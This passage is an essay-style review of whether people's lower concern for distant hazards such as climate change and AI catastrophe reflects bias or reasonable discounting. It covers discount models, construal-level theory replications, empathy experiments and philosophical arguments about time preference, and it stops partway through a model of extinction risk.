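# Is Lower Concern for Distant Hazards a Bias or Reasonable Discounting?

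## What is in dispute when people worry less about distant hazards

People tend to care less about a harm the later they expect it. Economists study this habit as discounting, psychologists study how a sense of distance changes thinking, and philosophers argue over whether the habit is a mistake. The argument matters most for large dangers that call for preparation, such as climate change and catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI). People often set the AI danger aside because it seemed decades away.

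A hazard is a possible source of harm, whether or not the harm ever occurs. If two hazards would each kill the same number of people, but one is due in 2 years and the other in 30, how much less concern does the later one deserve today? Equal concern is hard to defend because a great deal can happen in 28 extra years, but so is almost no concern if the deaths will be just as real when they come.

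### Probability, worry and effort

The probability people assign to a hazard, the worry they feel about it and the effort they give or support to address it can vary separately, though people often call all three "concern". A person can think a serious earthquake more likely than not within thirty years, yet feel no dread about it and never bolt a bookcase to the wall. Another person can be terrified of flying while putting the chance of a crash at one in several million. It is better to use "concern" only for worry, priority and effort, and to treat probability separately, because a low probability is one of the things that might justify low concern.

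Researchers who measure worry, perceived risk and desire for action separately find them related but distinct. Baron, Hershey and Kunreuther asked 122 members of the Society for Risk Analysis and 150 non-experts about various risks. In *Determinants of priority for risk reduction* they reported that worry largely explained who wanted more action, and that judgments of probability largely drove worry. So worry seems to connect people's beliefs about a risk to their desire for action, though the connections can be weak. In *Why worry?*, Ellen Peters and colleagues studied 195 people's attitudes to medical errors and found that worry predicted intended precautions better than perceived risk did. George Loewenstein and colleagues had already argued in *Risk as feelings* (2001) that people's emotional reactions to a risk often differ from their considered assessment of it.

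In a climate survey in France, Germany, Norway and the United Kingdom, majorities in all four countries expected mostly bad effects on their own country. This answer was far more common in France and Germany than in the other two, yet Germans reported less worry than the French. One explanation in *Expected climate change consequences and their role in explaining individual risk judgments* is that the question about effects gave no date, so people could expect harm and still feel that it was far in the future.

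The effort people put into reducing a risk can differ from their beliefs about it. The 2,072 participants in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (2025) responded sensibly to how far investment would reduce each risk, but gave too little to the risks that humanity was less likely to survive. (An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or a collapse without recovery.) Calling a risk a priority is weaker evidence of concern than effort, because a person may do so and then spend no money, time or vote on it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at a Harvard event that asked the audience separate questions about probability, confidence and global priority. The median probability they gave for existential risk from advanced AI, if it were developed unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent over the event, and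 afterwards 96 percent agreed that the risk should be a global priority.

AI risk complacency means worrying little about severe harm from AI, giving it low priority, or putting little effort into addressing it, whatever the reason. The term does not imply a mistake, and a person who is complacent in this sense may be right.

### Distance and discounting

Psychological distance is how far something feels from oneself, here and now. In *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010), the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman listed four dimensions of it: time, space, social distance, and hypotheticality, meaning how unlikely or unreal a thing seems. A flood that might strike strangers abroad in 2060 is distant on all four, while a near-certain flood next week in one's own street is close on all four. According to construal-level theory, people think about distant things more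 abstractly than about near ones. Trope and Liberman also held that the four kinds of distance are linked in the mind. This complicates any argument about distant hazards, because a harm that merely feels far off in time may also seem less likely.

Economists measure how much less people care about later harms with a discount factor, the fraction of full weight that a person gives to a later harm. A factor of 0.25 means the harm gets a quarter of the weight it would get now. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, distinguished two ideas that this number does not separate. Time discounting covers any reason for caring less about a future consequence, including uncertainty. Time preference is the narrower idea of preferring to have the benefit itself sooner. With hazards, pure time preference means giving a harm less weight only because it comes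 later. Gottlieb (2022), in *Discounting, Buck-Passing, and Existential Risk Mitigation*, gives the example of a radio contest winner who must choose between two certain prizes, a pleasant ski trip to Vermont this weekend and a lavish week in the Swiss Alps five years from now. A winner who takes Vermont because five years is too long to wait has a pure time preference.

Under exponential discounting, the standard model, the rate stays the same for every year of delay. With an annual rate ρ, a harm k years away has the discount factor

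D(k) = 1 / (1 + ρ)^k

At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the hazard due in 2 years keeps 0.91 of its weight, and the hazard due in 30 years keeps 0.23. Gottlieb notes that at the same rate, a death in 75 years counts for 2.58 percent of a death today.

Under hyperbolic discounting, the discount rate is high for short delays and falls as the delay grows. One formula for it is D(k) = 1 / (1 + αk). With α at 0.11, the 30-year hazard again gets a weight of 0.23, but the weight of the 2-year hazard drops to 0.82, while a hazard a century off gets 0.08, about eleven times its weight under the exponential rule. A falling rate can make people reverse their preferences. Frederick and colleagues describe someone who would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but would also rather have $100 now than $110 tomorrow. A government with such preferences might sincerely plan to pay for protection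 in ten years and then, when the time came, prefer to put it off again.

It is uncertain how far this applies to the two hazards, because much of the evidence comes from choices about money over short delays. Frederick and colleagues compared estimates across studies and found that discount rates fell as the time horizon lengthened, but not when they excluded studies with horizons of a year or less. People also discount losses less than gains, and in many experiments a good share prefer to take a loss immediately rather than postpone it.

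### How much less concern a person's beliefs warrant

A discount factor shows how much less someone worries about a distant hazard, but not why. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, the philosopher Derek Parfit considered an escape of radiation 400 years from now. Someone may be almost untroubled by it because they expect a countermeasure or a medical remedy by then, and so think deaths are less likely. They can still think that deaths in 400 years matter as much as deaths next year.

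Reasons of this sort can go into a calculation. The value of acting now against a hazard depends on:

- the chance that the hazard still arises (A)
- its severity (S)
- the chance that nobody solves the problem later (N)
- the chance that present work is still useful then (U)
- the value of the best other use of the effort.

The product A × S × N × U gives the expected value of the work, assuming for simplicity that useful work does the same amount of good whenever the hazard comes. The work is worth doing only if this value exceeds that of the best other use of the effort. In *The Significance Persistence Contingency Framework*, MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder similarly multiply three terms to value a lasting change in the world. Their "contingency" term resembles N, since it measures how much of the change's duration depends on the event that started it.

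Suppose, then, that someone thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the 30-year hazard still arises. If it does, they think there is a 0.5 chance that nobody will have found a solution in the meantime, and in that case a 0.6 chance that work done today will still be of use. Severity is the same as for a harm now, so it drops out of the comparison, and

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

Full concern is the concern a harm would get if it were certain and immediate, nobody else were about to solve it, and present work were sure to help. The warranted discount is the reduction from full concern that a person's own beliefs about probability, later solutions and the usefulness of early work would justify. For this person, the warranted discount reduces concern from 1 to 0.24, without any time preference.

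Now suppose the same person actually gives the hazard a hundredth of full concern. Their beliefs explain the fall to 0.24 but not the further fall to 0.01. This further fall, about 24-fold, is the unexplained discount.

Someone with none of these beliefs who discounted at 5 percent a year would also arrive at 0.23. The two people show the same level of concern, but one is making a forecast and the other is expressing a preference about when harm occurs. Even a hundredth of full concern could come entirely from beliefs, since chances of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.25 multiply to 0.01. The level of concern therefore can't be interpreted without knowing what the person believes. Any criterion for calling a judgment biased must also address whether those beliefs are reasonable, particularly if a feeling of distance has itself lowered the person's probability estimates.

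It is easy to count later solutions twice in this multiplication. If a person's 0.4 chance of disaster already allows for a later solution, halving the product for later solutions gives 0.12 instead of 0.24. Kian Mintz-Woo, who reads a discount factor as the probability that a policy makes its intended difference, warns against this sort of double-counting in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* (2019). If the 2-year hazard's chances are 0.95, 0.9 and 0.95, it deserves their product, 0.81, of full concern. The later hazard then deserves about 0.3 times as much concern as the earlier one.

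U is probably the hardest chance to estimate. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. Early research might address the wrong risk or take the wrong approach, others might have done it anyway, or later tools might have made it easier. That tenth already includes some of N, so using it for U and also taking off the full half for later solutions would count part of N twice. But Ord thought it equally plausible that early work to build up a field, or to correct its direction, could produce ten times as much value. For that kind of work, U is a multiplier, possibly well above 1, rather than a chance.

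The best alternative use of people's effort affects what they do more than how worried they feel. If full value is 1 and the same money would achieve 0.3 elsewhere, the person in the example has reason to spend it there rather than on the 30-year hazard, however worried they are.

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) made a calculation of this type for AI, using guesses by colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He compared safety work aimed at human-level AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at its arriving in 20 to 70 years. The median guess was that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival. Present work was guessed to be 1.5 times as well aimed at the early case, and the late case was expected to attract 10 times as much work in total, which lowers the value of each extra piece of it. Multiplying these figures gives 3.3, so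 work on early arrival came out about three times as valuable even though late arrival was thought more than four times as likely. Under a second model, in which work now attracts more work later, work on the late case was worth about 1.5 times as much as work on the early case. The figures are weak evidence about AI, because only five to eight people supplied each guess and they disagreed widely, but they show that the effort a scenario warrants can be far out of proportion to its probability.

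### The two positions

The dispute is about how large the unexplained discount is in real people, and about what causes it.

On one view, distance itself distorts judgment. People may accept that a catastrophe is fairly likely, that it would be terrible and that preparation would help, yet neither worry nor act because it feels distant. Gottlieb holds that humanity is largely short-sighted and systematically undervalues reducing existential risk. Yudkowsky (2008) argued that psychologists' findings about reproducible errors of reasoning are highly relevant to anyone assessing global catastrophic risks. Some who are sympathetic to the view do not consider it established. Schubert (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, left open whether great psychological distance changes people's frame of mind about the long-term future, and the experiments on distance are meant to test this. The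 view also does not imply that distance always makes judgment worse. Davies and Roy-Stang, reviewing biases that might affect AI safety, cite evidence that people neglect differences of scale more when a decision is close to them. The view does require that concern still fall with distance after accounting for everything people believe about the hazard.

On the other view, distant harms deserve less attention now, and people who give them less could state and defend their reasons. Forecasts decades ahead often fail, so the hazard may never arise, or may take a form that early work did not anticipate. Later generations will know more and have better tools, and may be able to deal with the danger at a fraction of today's cost. Present needs compete for the same money and attention, and meeting them does not depend on a forecast. Modest doubts also compound quickly, since three chances of 0.3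 multiply to less than 0.03. Defenders of this view need not claim that a death in 30 years matters less than a death today. Parfit thought it indefensible to discount harms merely because they are later, but he accepted that less concern about remote effects may often be permissible, because they are less likely to occur or will fall on people who are better off. Defenders expect that a careful account of people's beliefs would explain most of their lower concern, and they regard much AI risk complacency as a sensible ordering of priorities.

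## The case that distance distorts judgment of risk

Researchers who think distance distorts judgment often start from the gap between what people believe about a hazard and what they feel about it, but they disagree about what causes it.

### Who makes the charge

Elke Weber, a psychologist then at Columbia University, tried to explain in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006) why governments and citizens showed so little concern about climate change. She argued that worry drives people to manage risks, so people who feel no alarm about a hazard take no precautions against it. Recent personal experience strongly influences how people judge a risk, whereas the abstract, delayed harms of climate change stir no gut reaction. Consistent with her account, a cover story from the Association for Psychological Science reported a few years later that most Americans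 did not think they needed to worry personally about global warming, even if they believed it had begun or soon would.

Weber suggested simulating what warming would do to people's homes or to places they value. But she also cautioned that extra worry about warming could reduce concern about other risks, and that worry alone might not lead people to protect themselves sensibly. Her argument is only partly about distance, because it also applies to rare hazards that are close. If a valley floods once in two centuries, its residents know the flood only from description, even though the next one may come next week.

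*The Ostrich Paradox* (2017), Robert Meyer and Howard Kunreuther's book about why people prepare too little for disasters, describes six biases. One is myopia, the tendency to look only a short way ahead when comparing the immediate cost of protection with its later benefits. Suppose a flood barrier costs $1,500 and cuts a household's expected losses by $200 a year. Over ten years, at a discount rate of 5 percent, the savings are worth about $1,540 today, slightly more than the barrier costs. A household that counts only the first two years sees about $370 of benefit and decides against the barrier. It may have estimated the yearly risk correctly but ignored too many of the later years. However, a household that plans to move in two years might be right to count only those two.

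Writers on AI and other global catastrophes have mostly pointed to other errors. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, which Davies and Roy-Stang set out to extend to AI, covered more than a dozen biases. One is neglect of scale. In one experiment, people would give about $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000. Yudkowsky argued that this happens because nobody can feel an emotion a thousand times as strong as grief at one funeral. Another bias is judging a danger by how easily examples come to mind, which makes human extinction easy to underrate because nobody can remember it happening. Davies and Roy-Stang add normalcy bias, the tendency to expect events to go on as usual despite signs that they won't, and the ostrich effect, the tendency to avoid bad news.

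None of these errors requires the hazard to be far off. Davies and Roy-Stang illustrate normalcy bias with people who respond slowly to disaster warnings and evacuation orders, when the danger is close. They also recommend deciding in advance how AI companies should respond to dangerous capabilities, because they think people judge scale better from a distance. If they and Yudkowsky are right, many people may be mistakenly complacent about AI, but distance would not be the cause.

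### From distance to inaction

Construal-level theory gives a more general reason to expect distance itself to matter. People cannot directly experience an event that has not happened, and *Climate Change From a Distance* explains that, according to the theory, they get beyond their immediate experience by thinking more abstractly. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, give the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks of well-dressed people and the value of celebrating a couple's love, but the day before, the guest thinks about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, which defends the theory, attributes this difference to the broad features of a thing changing less over distance than its details do.

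To get from there to inaction takes two more claims. One is that abstract thoughts move people less than concrete ones. The other is Weber's, that people who feel little do little. Applied to a pandemic expected in thirty years, the argument runs as follows:

1. Because the pandemic is far off, people think of it as "a global health emergency" and don't picture a parent struggling for breath in a crowded ward.
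2. The general phrase produces less fear and pity than the picture would.
3. With little fear or pity to prompt them, people neither prepare nor press their governments to prepare.

Someone who knows almost nothing about the hospitals of thirty years from now is right to think about them abstractly. Thinking abstractly about the distant future would distort judgment if it then weakened people's feelings about a hazard while their beliefs about it stayed the same.

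It is also unclear whether abstract thought should weaken concern. In construal-level theory, abstract thought is largely about purposes, and concrete thought is about the means of achieving them. A person who thinks abstractly about a pandemic should therefore think of the lives at stake, while a person who thinks concretely works out where to store masks. Distance might then make people less likely to plan or prepare for a hazard without making them worry about it less or give it lower priority.

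The last step of the argument, that distance leads to inaction, has been tested longest in research on climate change. Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) reviewed that research in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* and concluded that most people already see climate change as happening now and close by, and that making it seem closer does not reliably lead them to act. *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior* points out that many of the findings that do link closeness to action are correlations. People who already care about climate change may see it as close because they care.

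### Less distress for the same injury

Experiments on sympathy provide better evidence for the charge. *Intertemporal Empathy Decline* (Coleman and DeSteno, 2024) reports four that tested whether people feel less for someone who will suffer later, with 4,698 American participants in total. In the first, 399 people read about a woman named Mary who trips while jogging, breaks her ankle and is left in severe pain. Some read that this happened in 2022, then the present, and others that it happened in 2047. Participants rated their own distress at Mary's situation and the pain she was in on nine-point scales. The 2047 group reported roughly half a point less distress than the 2022 group, but the two groups' ratings of her pain did not differ significantly.

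Psychologists often express such a gap as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. If d is 0.25, a randomly chosen member of the higher group outscores a randomly chosen member of the lower group about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the groups did not differ. The gap in distress over Mary's ankle had a d of 0.23. In the second experiment, 672 people read about Mary wheezing and short of breath in either 2023 or 2048, and d was 0.28. Both effects are small and in the same direction.

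These results are stronger evidence that distance distorts judgment than people's choices about money are. Somebody who takes $100 now over $110 next month may doubt that the second payment will arrive, need the cash this week, or find the comparison hard to work out. None of these reasons applies to Mary's fall, which is certain and causes the same injury in both versions. Readers can't help her in either year, so it doesn't matter whether others will solve the problem or whether early work will last. The warranted discount from the earlier calculation is therefore close to zero, and nearly all of the drop in distress counts as unexplained discount.

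Participants may not have thought the suffering was equal. In both experiments, those who read about the future rated Mary's pain slightly lower (d = 0.15 and 0.14). Neither difference was significant alone, but pooled they give about 0.14, with a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of roughly 0.02 to 0.26, so a small real difference is likely on these figures. However, Coleman and DeSteno repeated the first experiment with only the question about pain and again found no significant difference. Even if participants did expect a little less pain, the drop in distress was nearly twice as large. A harder problem is that readers may picture the Mary of 2047 as a stranger from another generation and care less about her for that reason, rather than because of the date.

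The third experiment extended the delay to 200 years and added real money. Coleman and DeSteno gave 2,448 people the chance to donate up to $20 to the Clean Air Task Force, a charity that works to reduce air pollution, and told them that the decisions of five randomly chosen participants would be carried out. Some read that donations would help people with respiratory illness today, and others that they would help people 200 years from now. On a nine-point scale that combined distress and concern, average empathy was 6.03 for present sufferers and 5.33 for future ones (d = 0.34).

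That is a small drop for two centuries. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a harm 200 years away would keep less than a ten-thousandth of its weight. These ratings can't be converted into a discount factor, because a 6 does not mean exactly twice as much empathy as a 3. But a rating of 5.33 for future sufferers is far from indifference. If people give a distant hazard a hundredth of the concern their own beliefs warrant, a decline in empathy of this size is unlikely to be the main reason.

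The effect on donations was smaller still. People gave $10.50 on average to help present sufferers and $9.89 to help future ones (d = 0.09). Coleman and DeSteno argue that even this gap could mean 3.8 million Americans giving less to causes that help future generations. In their statistical model, lower empathy accounted for the whole gap, but participants rated their empathy after deciding how much to give, and some may have adjusted their ratings to match their gift. The gap could also be warranted, because a donor may reasonably doubt that $10 given today will help anyone breathe in two centuries, even if the charity says it will.

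In the second experiment, participants who read about Mary being ill in 2048 felt less distress than those who read about her being ill in the present, but they gave future people more moral weight. Asked afterwards how far they agreed that people born in 25, 50 or 100 years should count equally with people alive today, they averaged 4.33 on a seven-point scale, against 3.81 for the other group. They were also less inclined to treat three patients now instead of 300 in fifty years. Coleman and DeSteno think that imagining any future sufferer makes people value future lives more, but that their weaker distress limits the increase.

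Coleman and DeSteno suspected that people feel less empathy for people in the future because they imagine the future less vividly. In their last experiment, with 1,179 participants, one group spent 30 seconds picturing Mary 200 years from now, including the expression on her face and the sounds she made. That group's empathy matched what other participants felt for a present-day Mary. But no group did the same exercise for the present-day Mary, and it might well have raised empathy for her too. So although the brief exercise offset the decline in empathy, the experiment doesn't establish that less vivid imagination caused it.

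### Does distance make people think abstractly?

Hundreds of published experiments test predictions from construal-level theory, and a 2015 review that combined their results estimated that distance has a medium-sized effect on abstract thinking. To test the theory more rigorously, Calderon and her colleagues recruited 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions, fixed their main analysis before collecting data, and tested 11,775 people.

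Participants filled in versions of the same questionnaire, which lists everyday activities and offers two descriptions of each. For "locking a door", the concrete choice is "putting a key in the lock" and the abstract one is "securing the house". The score is the number of abstract choices. Calderon and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one kind of distance and to a near or distant version of it. For time and space, they repeated well-known experiments. They found no suitable experiments to repeat for the other two kinds of distance, so they adapted the same method. A positive d means distance made people choose more abstract descriptions, as the theory predicts.

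| Kind of distance | Near version | Distant version | Original d | New d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Doing the activities tomorrow | Doing them next year | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | Moving to a home just outside one's own city | Moving to one near a far-off city | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Likelihood | Helping a friend who has a 95 percent chance of moving | Helping one who has a 5 percent chance | – | 0.03 |
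| Social | Imagining someone similar to oneself | Imagining someone dissimilar | – | −0.27 |

Only the effect of time was in the predicted direction and distinguishable from zero, though barely. People who imagined next year chose the abstract description for an average of 9.41 of 19 activities, compared with 9.09 for people who imagined tomorrow. An effect as large as the original would have been a difference of three to four activities. Results also varied between activities, with five clearly showing the predicted effect and five showing the opposite.

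The reversed result for social distance came from a flaw in the questionnaire. Its abstract descriptions tend to sound more flattering than the concrete ones, and participants chose flattering descriptions for people like themselves. Once Calderon and colleagues controlled for this, the social effect shrank to 0.006, effectively zero.

The small samples in earlier studies are a more likely explanation than a weak manipulation of distance or an insensitive questionnaire. The original experiment on time had 32 participants and the median experiment in the field had 70, but an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.08 requires nearly 5,000. With only a few dozen people, a small true effect reaches statistical significance only when chance inflates it, so if journals prefer significant results, many published estimates will be too large. The manipulation of distance seems strong enough,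 because other participants who rated the near and distant versions saw large differences in distance (d between 0.98 and 1.98). In earlier tests, questionnaire scores also changed substantially (d = 1.42) when researchers directly asked people to think abstractly or concretely.

The *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) makes it less likely that the laboratories happened to choose two unrepresentative experiments to repeat. The researchers, who presented the audit in Budapest at a meeting of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, drew 20 published studies at random and repeated each with two and a half times the original number of participants, for a total of 6,513. Nineteen failed to replicate. The average effect was a correlation below 0.10, or a d of at most about 0.2. Some small effects may still be real, but the original studies had too few participants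 to detect them reliably.

In *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, the theory's defenders object that the laboratories included many participants who were inattentive or not native speakers of the study's language, that translations lost the original meaning, and that some versions of distance were confusing, weak or mixed up with how flattering the descriptions sounded. They also report a reanalysis of some of the data and a new replication, both of which show an effect of time on abstract thinking. A second commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, also raises concerns about design and measurement, and asks psychologists to revise theories as evidence accumulates rather than declare each one a success or failure.

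Some of these objections have merit. About 17 percent of participants failed a question that checked whether they remembered what they had been asked to imagine. The questionnaire also covers only one kind of abstraction, why versus how, and Calderon and colleagues mention evidence that a modified version may show larger effects of time. But their corrections don't produce an effect close to the original one. The effect of time stayed at 0.08 when they excluded people who failed the check, though that estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. Allowing for flattering descriptions raised it to 0.12. They found no evidence that results varied by language or country, which is evidence against bad translation being the main problem. The defenders may be right that distance in time makes people think a little more abstractly, but an effect near 0.1 would be too weak to support much of the argument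 about neglected hazards.

### What is left of the charge

If distance reduced distress only by making people think more abstractly, its effect on distress could be no larger than its effect on abstract thinking. This assumes simple, proportional effects, where each step passes on at most the whole of the effect before it. The effect on abstract thinking was 0.08, so distress should have dropped by 0.08 or less, but Coleman and DeSteno found drops of 0.23 to 0.34. The comparison is rough, since one set of experiments compared tomorrow with next year and the other compared the present with 25 or 200 years ahead. Still, something else must account for most of the drop, unless the effect on abstract thinking grows much larger over decades or the questionnaire misses the kind of abstract thinking that matters.

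The finding that distance reduces sympathy still stands, because Coleman and DeSteno asked people directly how distressed they felt, and their answers don't depend on a link between distance and abstract thought. Neither do the experiments in which people discount money, the surveys in which they value lives saved later less than lives saved now, or Weber's claim that people worry most about what they have lived through. Faint mental images may also cause weak feeling. The failure of the questionnaire experiments doesn't rule this out, because a person can think about the purpose of an action and still picture it in detail.

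Critics of complacency lose a general reason to expect distance to distort judgment. If time, space, social distance and unlikelihood all made people think abstractly, and abstract thinking dulled concern, critics could suspect distortion wherever a hazard seemed remote. Without that mechanism, they have to show the distortion separately for each hazard while holding people's beliefs fixed. Coleman and DeSteno came close to doing this for a broken ankle. An AI catastrophe is a harder case because people disagree about whether it will happen and what anyone could usefully do about it now. Coleman and DeSteno suggest that harms from technology that does not yet exist may be especially hard to imagine, since people have so little experience to draw on. That could make the loss of sympathy larger for AI than for a broken ankle, but their experiments did not test this.

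## Whether a harm counts for less because it comes later

The readers who felt less distress over Mary's later accident were mistaken only if its date was not a good reason to care less. Moral philosophers broadly agree that it was not, but several economists and a few philosophers defend giving later harms less weight.

### The argument that a date is not a reason

The philosopher Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, argued that if a person's own happiness is good, anyone else's equal happiness must be equally desirable. He also thought that, from an impartial point of view, when someone lives cannot affect how much their happiness is worth. The economist Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weak imagination, much as Coleman and DeSteno did almost a century later.

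In *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate*, Parfit (1981) considered six arguments for discounting. He replied to most of them that people should discount directly for whatever matters and often accompanies delay, not for the delay itself. For example, if later generations will be richer, an extra dollar will do them less good. But some of their members may be poor, and a discount rate gives less weight to the claims of the poor as well as the rich.

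Interest on money doesn't make a later harm less bad, though it is a more tempting reason for discounting. Suppose a policy will cause a child to be born with a genetic deformity, and the government will pay the child $100,000. The government must set aside nearly the whole sum now if the child is born next year, but only $38,000, invested at 5 percent, if the child is born in 20 years. The deformity is just as bad in either case, and if nobody is going to pay compensation, the interest rate is irrelevant. A government that included the interest rate in a general discount on harm might overlook this.

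If deaths are discounted at 5 percent a year, one death today would outweigh almost 300 million deaths from Parfit's escape of radiation 400 years from now.

Utilitarians like Sidgwick oppose pure time preference, and so do some philosophers who reject utilitarianism. Mogensen's *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿?* quotes John Rawls, a leading critic of utilitarianism, who saw no grounds for pure time preference, and John Broome, who wrote that many philosophers find it reprehensible.

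### The sacrifice that impartiality would demand

In *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, the economist Arrow (1995) found equal treatment of all generations reasonable in itself but thought it would require too much sacrifice from the living. He used an argument from another economist, Tjalling Koopmans, about an investment open only to the present generation, in which every dollar given up yields a small benefit in each later year, forever. If all generations count equally, the endless gains outweigh the finite loss, so the present generation should keep giving up more until it has almost nothing left.

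A less artificial version lets every generation invest. Ramsey had shown that a community which weighs all years equally should then save a fraction 1/θ of its income, where θ measures how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If θ is 1.5, doubling someone's income cuts the value of their next dollar to about 35 percent of what it was. Arrow cited estimates of 1.5 or less, which imply saving at least two-thirds of all income. In Ramsey's own illustration, which used invented figures, a family earning £500 a year should have saved about £300, and he admitted that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

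Arrow concluded that a generation may give its own welfare extra weight. He drew on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who held that people need not always do what would be best from an impartial standpoint. Each generation would favour itself and treat distant generations alike. But no generation can bind the next, which will also favour itself. Arrow argued that saving would then follow roughly the path that a constant discount rate produces. He very tentatively put the rate of pure time preference at about 1 percent a year.

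Parfit had already answered the argument from sacrifice. If people believe that no generation has to give up more than a certain amount, they should limit the sacrifice rather than give later harms less weight. If we could prevent either a minor catastrophe soon or a major one much later for the same cost, preventing the major one would require no extra sacrifice, yet a discount rate could still favour preventing the minor one. This reply seems right. If enough people alive today were in need, helping them could also require nearly everything we have, and discounting later harms would not reduce that sacrifice. Arrow's objection would apply to precautions against a pandemic or an AI catastrophe only if they took a large share of national income.

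### Preferences about one's own future

Economists usually treat time preference as a taste. On this view, the radio contest winner who takes the weekend in Vermont is no more irrational than someone who prefers tea to coffee, even though the choice may bring less pleasure overall. Only inconsistency can be criticized, such as the preference reversals that hyperbolic discounting can produce.

Time-neutralists, who think a person should care equally about all parts of their own life, reply that timing alone is as arbitrary a reason to care less within a life as it is between lives. *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* defends them against the philosopher Craig Callender. It argues that his arguments show at most that anyone who permits a preference for nearer pleasures should also permit the inconsistent kind. If that is correct, the economists' position is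 hard to defend. In *Rationality and Time Bias*, Podgorski also finds it surprisingly difficult to justify the common view that some ways of caring about time are rational and others are not.

This dispute can stay open here, because being allowed to neglect one's own later years doesn't make it acceptable to neglect other people's. A smoker may be entitled to sacrifice his lungs at seventy for pleasure at thirty, but a factory owner can't use the same impatience to excuse a leak that will poison the neighbours in thirty years.

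### Partiality to closer people

People have special reasons to care about those close to them. Mogensen points out that he can care more about his wife than about a stranger without thinking the stranger matters less. Similarly, people might favour their children over their grandchildren, and their grandchildren over later descendants. He calls this discounting for kinship.

Parfit had two replies, which Broome later endorsed. The first was that special relations make no difference when our acts may inflict severe harm. Mogensen finds this hard to believe, since most people think it worse to steer a runaway trolley into one's own child than into a stranger, and his objection seems right. Parfit's second reply is stronger. He argued that partiality should level off, because hardly anyone cares more about the fifth generation than the sixth, and that a distant descendant should never count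 for less than a stranger alive today. If so, Mogensen calculated in his talk *The Only Ethical Argument for Positive Delta?* (2019), discounting people 500 years from now by the equivalent of 1.5 percent a year would require us to value one living relative above 1,710 living strangers.

Kinship also gives an individual no reason to favour an unrelated stranger in 2030 over an unrelated stranger in 2130. Mogensen suggests that humanity acting together might have such a reason. Suppose two mothers can save two of three drowning people, but only by working together, and each has a son among the three. Together they have most reason to save both boys, even though neither mother has a reason of her own to prefer the other's son to the third person. Similarly, the next generation are the children of everyone now alive, taken as a group. This reasoning may fit a shared decision such as global climate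 policy, but the partiality would still level off.

Greene (2024), in *Social bias, not time bias*, argues that apparent time preference between generations is really partiality to socially closer people. In experiments, people's preference for having good things sooner shrinks or disappears when they choose for somebody else. This preference also seems tied to the experience of waiting, which people no longer have after they die. Greene borrows a case from Tyler Cowen and Parfit in which Cleopatra's extra helping of dessert causes a death many centuries later. She might care little about the victim, but it is hard to believe she would care less about a commoner in 2022 than about one in 1522. She might care more about a queen in either year, because a queen would be socially closer to her.

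Law, Amormino and colleagues (2026), in *Social discounting outpredicts temporal discounting in intergenerational judgment*, tested the idea on 5,801 students in 12 countries. They measured how much each student discounted rewards for socially distant people and delayed rewards, and how much the student cared about future generations. Both kinds of discounting predicted lower concern, but social discounting predicted it better. The result supports Greene's emphasis on social distance and counts against leaving time out of the explanation. But correlations among students can't show what causes the lower concern.

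If Greene is right, people who care less about future generations can't be accused of basing their concern on an arbitrary date. They still have to defend their partiality, just as people who give nothing to strangers abroad must. Partiality also does little to justify neglecting a harm 15 years away, because the victims would include one's own family and friends.

Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, offer a different defence, based on who can help. In their example, miners are trapped in two shafts, and rescuers in shaft A can reach everyone, while rescuers in shaft B can reach only the miners in B. If every rescuer cared equally about everyone, the miners in B would receive more care in total, so Beard and Kaczmarek think rescuers in A should give priority to the miners in A. Living people are like the miners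 in A because only other living people can help them, whereas future people can also be helped by their own contemporaries. The argument is weakest for a hazard that only people alive now can prevent, because future people's contemporaries can't help them avoid it. Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that preferring present wellbeing probably does not weaken the case for reducing existential risk.

### The chance that nobody will be there to be harmed

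Impartial writers usually accept one discount that grows with time, for the chance that humanity will die out before the harm can affect anyone. Nicholas Stern, who rejected pure time preference in his review of climate economics for the British government, allowed 0.1 percent a year for this chance. At that rate, a harm a century away keeps about 90 percent of its weight. The allowance is a judgment about probability, so it belongs in the warranted discount, as part of the chance that the hazard still arises.

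Beard and Kaczmarek add that only background risk, meaning the risk that the choice under consideration would not change, can serve as a discount. A government deciding whether to pay for asteroid defence can discount the benefits for the chance that a pandemic kills everyone first, but not for the chance that an asteroid does, because the defence would prevent that loss.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, built a model of how extinction risk affects patience. Each year humanity faces a chance M of extinction, and each person faces a separate chance m of dying. A purely selfish person multiplies the weight of each further year by (1 − M)(1 − m), since either event would end their enjoyment. Someone who cares about a whole family line also counts births, at a rate b, so the yearly factor is

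(1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b)

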